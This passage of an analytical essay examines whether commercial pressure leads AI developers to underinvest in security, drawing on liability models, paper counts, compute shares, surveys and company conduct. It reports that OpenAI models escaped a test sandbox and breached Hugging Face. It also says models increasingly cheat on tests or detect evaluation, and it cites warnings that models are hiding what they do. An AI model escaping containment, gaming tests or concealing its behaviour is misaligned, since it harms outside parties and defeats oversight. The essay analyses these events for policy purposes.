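The main reply to the claim that accuracy-driven funding may neglect security is that customers will pay for security themselves, because no company will give valuable work to an agent that a stranger can hijack. CNAS considers this plausible for businesses, which AI insiders expect to become the largest source of revenue. Businesses tend to be cautious, have security staff and may face lawsuits if a system fails. Developers could then compete to show that their models are reliable. Governments are even more cautious, though some may press developers to remove safeguards from military or police systems.

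The reply holds only if the customer is the one who suffers. This is often true of prompt injection, since a company whose agent leaks its emails is the victim. It is less true of jailbreaks. If a chatbot helps a stranger make a weapon, its other customers lose little, and many would prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. The people whose data a model leaks may not be customers either. Customer demand therefore explains recent progress on prompt injection better than it explains Anthropic's classifiers against questions about weapons.

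Customers also need a good chance of finding out about poor security. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) model this with firms that lose all their sales in a round if buyers discover that they ignored precautions. Suppose two firms share a market worth $12 million a round, precautions cost $1 million, and a firm that skips them develops twice as fast and so gets twice its rival's share. If both take precautions, each earns $5 million. If only one does, the other earns $8 million, or nothing if buyers find out. Skipping precautions is therefore more profitable on average when the chance of discovery is below 37.5%. A prize for finishing the race first would raise that threshold.

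Finally, customers can choose a secure product only if one is available. CNAS warns that businesses unable to identify one may buy a riskier model than they want or buy nothing. Individual consumers put less pressure on developers because they rarely study how a product handles their data and have little reason to consider harm to others. Developers face no customer pressure over models they use only internally.

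### What liability, certification and disclosure would change

Liability raises the developer's share of the damage. In the example, raising it from a tenth to the whole increases security spending from $1 million to $4 million. But full liability can be too much if customers benefit from accuracy by more than they pay for it. Suppose each million spent on accuracy gives customers another $3 million of benefit beyond the price. The best choice for society is then $3 million of security. Choi and colleagues show that the right liability is

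L = D/(1 + C)

where D is the total damage and C is the customers' benefit for each dollar the developer earns. Here C is 1, so the developer should bear half the damage, and it then does choose $3 million. Choi and colleagues add that firms may still release products too early if being first pays well enough, even when liability is set correctly.

Bankruptcy also weakens liability. Suppose the $80 million of expected damage comes from a 5% chance of a $1.6 billion disaster. A developer with only $160 million can pay at most a tenth of the damage, so it will choose its security spending as if it bore only that tenth, whatever the law requires. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. Full cover priced at the expected damage would cost $40 million for a developer that spends $1 million on security, and $5 million for one that spends $4 million. But insurers would have to be able to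 tell how secure each developer is, and CNAS reports that some major insurers are excluding AI from general policies because they can't measure the risk. Surnow also notes that it is legally unsettled whether a model's provider is liable for an attack carried out with the model.

Certification sets a minimum level of protection instead of a price. Suppose a regulator allows sales only with the protection that $4 million buys. The developer complies even if it bears just a tenth of the damage, because it still keeps $47.5 million from its $20 million budget. Rivals must meet the same standard, so none gains an advantage by ignoring it, but they may still race in other ways. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5% lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, partly because labs also put more of their computing into capability.

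A certificate is also only as reliable as the test behind it. Anderson reports that when software vendors began paying for their own security evaluations, they could shop around for the most lenient evaluator. The developer in the example would gain $5.5 million by passing with only $1 million of security, so it could afford to pay a lenient evaluator well. That incentive would disappear if the regulator chose and paid the evaluator, but the evaluator would still need to test models against attackers as strong as the real ones.

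Disclosure affects security spending through the model's price. Suppose the developer bears 10% of the damage, customers bear 30% and outsiders bear 60%. If customers can see how secure the model is, they will subtract their expected losses from what they pay for it. The developer then chooses as if it bore 40% of the damage and spends $3 million on security. If outsiders bore the other 90%, customers would have no reason to pay less, and disclosure would leave security spending at $1 million. For this reason, CNAS recommends combining transparency with clearer liability, support for AI insurance and stricter government purchasing. For models that developers keep to themselves, it recommends mandatory disclosure of the most serious risks to the government.

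## Surveys, budgets and company conduct

If accuracy-driven funding leaves security behind, we would expect security to get little of the money and computing that go into AI, and developers to do less security work when they are in a hurry. Most of the available figures count work on "safety", which is broader than security because it also covers models that misbehave without an attacker.

### Research papers

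About 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety, according to a Georgetown University analysis summarised in DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). Since then, the share has grown quickly at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The figures below come from using a language model to classify every paper accepted at these conferences, based on its title and abstract. They exclude NeurIPS 2026, which has not taken place yet.

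| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

The conference shares for 2019 to 2022 are all below Georgetown's 2%, probably because Georgetown used a broader definition, so the two counts don't form a single series. But the conference count uses one definition throughout, so its rise is probably real.

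Security papers, meaning those on adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or safeguards, account for 783 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 and 1.4% of all accepted papers. These figures are probably too low, because the count has no category for data poisoning or leakage of training data.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues had asked scientists to give security research more weight when reviewing papers. The trend is in the direction they wanted, but the count doesn't show whether reviewers became more favourable to safety work or researchers submitted more of it.

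Most of the growth came from outside the specialist groups. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation, funder or AI company with a safety team. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. Since 2019, 120 papers have acknowledged Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and ten have acknowledged the next most credited charitable funder. Safety research at universities seems to depend less on a few committed funders than it once did, though acknowledgments don't show how much anyone paid.

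Developers' own publications are harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) classified the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and, more slowly, at DeepMind, but falling steadily at Anthropic. Anthropic may have started to write more about its products rather than cut its safety research. The method also gives a short announcement the same weight as a year of research, and developers have reason to keep some security work secret from attackers.

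### Computing and cash

A developer's use of computing is better evidence of its priorities, because chip time used for safety cannot be used to make a model more capable. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research carried out by AI systems took about 12%.

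The 6% covers one week at one company. It leaves out salaries, and presumably the computing that runs safeguards such as classifiers while customers use the models. It also depends on what Anthropic chose to call safety work. Ren and colleagues' warning about safetywashing applies to budgets as well as benchmarks, because a company could count research as safety work even if it mainly makes its models more capable.

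In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside. It also expects the figures to shift if developers coordinate on the pace of development. Anthropic thus accepts that its allocation depends partly on what its rivals do, as the models of racing assume.

Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that served customers rather than research, so if the July share held for the whole quarter, safety research used less than $600 million worth of computing.

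Spending on safety can grow quickly even if it is a small share of the budget. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and now spends at about 90 times that rate. If safety's share had fallen by nine tenths since then, it would still receive about nine times as much money. Whether that would be enough depends on how much harder the models have become to secure.

Anthropic could easily afford more security researchers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Computing is scarcer, since Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion worth and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. The claim that accuracy-driven funding leaves security behind is therefore more plausible for Anthropic as a claim about computing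 and time than about money.

Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company will admit outside evaluators voluntarily, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. That position could reflect indifference to safety, but it also fits the economic models' finding that a lab achieves much less by slowing down alone.

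None of these figures shows that 6% is too little. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing between capability research, safety research and customers. Extra computing for safety can come from either of the other two. Taking it from customers leaves the development schedule unchanged, but customers get less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but customers wait longer for better models. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain from those models.

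In the model's main scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% if the lab takes computing from customers and uses much of it for safety early on. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. If the lab also cuts capability research, these figures fall by at most another percentage point under the rules Gan tested, partly because the model limits how long any advance may be delayed. A lab in this position could become considerably safer without falling behind its competitors, as long as its customers accept less service.

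The starting probabilities are assumptions, so the model can't determine how much safety research Anthropic needs. In the model, the best share changes over time and depends on how productive safety research is and what customers lose, which makes a single percentage hard to judge. A lab that spends 6% on very productive research may be safer than one that spends 20% on research that produces nothing useful.

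### Companies that use AI

Developers have more reason to invest in security if their customers care about it. The consulting firm BCG surveyed about 300 heads of cybersecurity worldwide. More than 80% were continuing to increase their budgets into 2027, and cybersecurity spending had grown by 12% in 2025, more than the expected 7%. These budgets cover all of a company's systems, not just AI.

Protection for AI itself was much less common. Only 41% of respondents had formal policies for governing AI, 23% monitored or logged what their AI agents did, and fewer than 20% had tools to detect prompt injection. BCG attributes the gaps to security teams having to protect AI on top of everything they already protected. Companies that neglect AI security may still be spending heavily on security in general.

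A company without a detector isn't necessarily exposed, because it may not use agents that read untrusted text, may restrict what its agents can do, or may rely on the developer's own safeguards. The percentages appear to include companies with no agents to monitor.

In the survey, 89% of companies had experienced AI-enabled attacks in the previous 12 months, and 35% had suffered significant financial or operational damage from them. In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI, for instance to write a convincing fraudulent email. Such an attack can succeed against a company that uses no AI, so these figures provide little evidence about the security of AI models.

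Companies with more of the AI controls were far less likely to report serious harm from exploited AI weaknesses or from data leaking into AI tools. The controls may have prevented harm, but companies that adopt them probably also have better security in other ways. BCG also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells advice to companies and wrote up the results partly for investors and security vendors.

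A survey by Deloitte, another firm that sells advice, found something similar among companies already using AI. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, cites its finding that almost a quarter of these companies made at least moderate use of agents. Only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two figures are close enough that the heavier users could in principle be the well-governed ones, but they don't show how much the two groups overlap.

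Both surveys rely on companies' self-reports, and neither measures what developers do. They matter to the funding claim mainly because they show that many customers have not yet put basic protections in place for AI. A customer who doesn't look for prompt injection is less likely to notice which developer prevents it best, so developers can expect less reward for preventing it.

### Less time for outside testers

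In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that developers were giving them far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many also had to share a single connection with other testers, which limited how many requests they could send and kept them from finishing large tests in time.

Testing has also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a hacking benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. One leading AI developer dismissed the problem and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open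 internet instead.

Testers have little power to demand better conditions, because developers let them in voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". This resembles Anderson's example of software vendors who could choose a lenient evaluator. Here the developer controls access rather than payment, but in both cases a tester who causes trouble may lose the next assignment.

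The funding claim predicts shorter testing, which is some of the most direct evidence for it. But Axios does not give the number of testers affected or name the developers responsible. Developers also test models themselves, and they may have spent more time on that as they gave outside testers less. Models also increasingly cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested, which would make a week of testing less informative even if developers were in no hurry.

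### The Hugging Face breach

A week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other computers, and they escaped.

This was a failure to contain the models, not a security failure in the sense used here, because nobody had tricked them. It is still relevant to the funding claim because the damage fell on a company that had no part in the test, which makes it an externality.

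The breach also exposed a gap in the usual approach to testing, because checks before public release come too late if a model can do damage during a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with the wrong goals would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training, which would require developers to give them even more access.

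Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause, it strengthened its research systems and had people attack them to look for weaknesses. As of mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

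The breach was one of two reasons for the pause. The other was that on 7 August, OpenAI's then unreleased Astra did so well on internal tests that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking risk under its own rules. Astra had not been involved in the breach.

OpenAI also introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, increasing the computing that work requires by about 20%. The company said it would not pass the expense on to customers. The 20% figure measures added computing, not lost accuracy. The effect on OpenAI's total computing depends on how much work the system covers. If the riskiest work made up a quarter of the total, for example, the total would rise by 5%.

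The pause is good evidence against a strong version of the funding claim, that developers never give up time for security. OpenAI accepted a delay while Anthropic, one of its main rivals, said it had no need to slow down. But two weeks is only about a twelfth of a six-month lead. OpenAI also paused after its models had already broken into another company, and a developer that responds seriously to a visible incident may still spend too little on preventing the next one.

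Anthropic has also given up sales by restricting access to Mythos. These decisions show that competition doesn't override every concern about misuse, but nobody can observe how developers would behave without competition. Without rivals, OpenAI might have paused for longer or built a better sandbox before it tested the models, but it might also have had less money to spend on either.

### Whether the market rewards caution

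Some of the pressure on developers comes from businesses that want better security. BCG found that security chiefs slightly prefer the leading AI developers to established security companies such as CrowdStrike when buying AI-based security tools, so developers can earn money from security products. A tool that protects a customer's network does not make the underlying model harder to hijack, but customers would have little use for a security tool that attackers could easily turn against them.

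Customers are willing to pay more for tools that work, according to BCG, but many sellers promise more than they deliver. That makes it harder for buyers to tell which products are good, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

Jackson argues more broadly that caution can be a competitive advantage. In the long run, AI's value to a company is the benefit it brings minus the damage from accidents and misuse. Suppose one company adopts AI immediately, gains $10 million a year and loses $6 million a year to incidents. A second company waits two years to prepare, then gains the same $10 million a year but loses only $2 million. The second company catches up at the end of the fourth year and is ahead from then on. These numbers are invented, and Jackson's own scenarios are also hypothetical.

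The argument is weaker for a developer whose mistakes mostly harm others. Even for companies that use AI, caution pays off only if incidents are frequent or expensive enough. A company that expects to lose $1 million a year to incidents would gain little by waiting two years to prevent them.

### Investors and insurers

Since going public, Anthropic has also had to answer to shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board. These rules allow the directors to spend more on security than would maximise profit, but don't require them to spend a minimum amount.

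Opinions differ on how much protection this offers. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks suited to ordinary corporate governance rather than AI safety, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes a company worth $1 trillion that is losing allies in the safety movement it grew out of. That loss is a sign of distrust, but it doesn't show how much the company spends.

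About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing for investors cover threats to the business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). One is that its technology could endanger humanity, a concern that Anthropic acknowledges some people inside the company share. Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its safety research. If the model misbehaved while doing this work, it could introduce weaknesses into Anthropic's systems or into later models. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they are getting better at hiding what they do.

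Such warnings give investors information they can act on, but they also help protect a company from lawsuits if something goes wrong. A long list of risks is therefore weak evidence that a company is doing much about them.

Anthropic also warns in the filing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance can still give developers a reason to prevent smaller losses, such as a leak of customer data, but for the largest losses it would not fully make up for the limits that bankruptcy places on liability.

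### Governments and common standards

Governments can push developers to be more or less cautious. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Nolan, the company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

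This dispute concerns what customers may do with a model, not how well it resists attack. It is still relevant to the funding claim because a major customer penalised Anthropic for keeping a restriction. Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra guarantees as a result. It kept the restriction anyway, so the prospect of losing business does not always decide what a developer does.

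Safeguards against misuse were largely voluntary when CNAS published its report in May 2026. Developers of open-weight models cannot enforce them, because anyone with enough technical skill can download such a model and remove its safeguards. A developer that invests in strict safeguards may therefore lose customers to a free model without them, while people who want to misuse AI switch to it too.

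A common standard could reduce the advantage developers gain by doing less safety work. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a safety standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would operate without government oversight, so the companies would be writing rules for themselves. A developer outside the group could still release its models sooner.

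Public opinion may eventually lead to stricter rules. In a poll that CNAS cites, 57% of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and 34% thought the opposite. Opposition to new data centres has become a political issue in some places. But Americans have had a mostly negative view of social media companies for several years, and that has not led to substantial changes in regulation.
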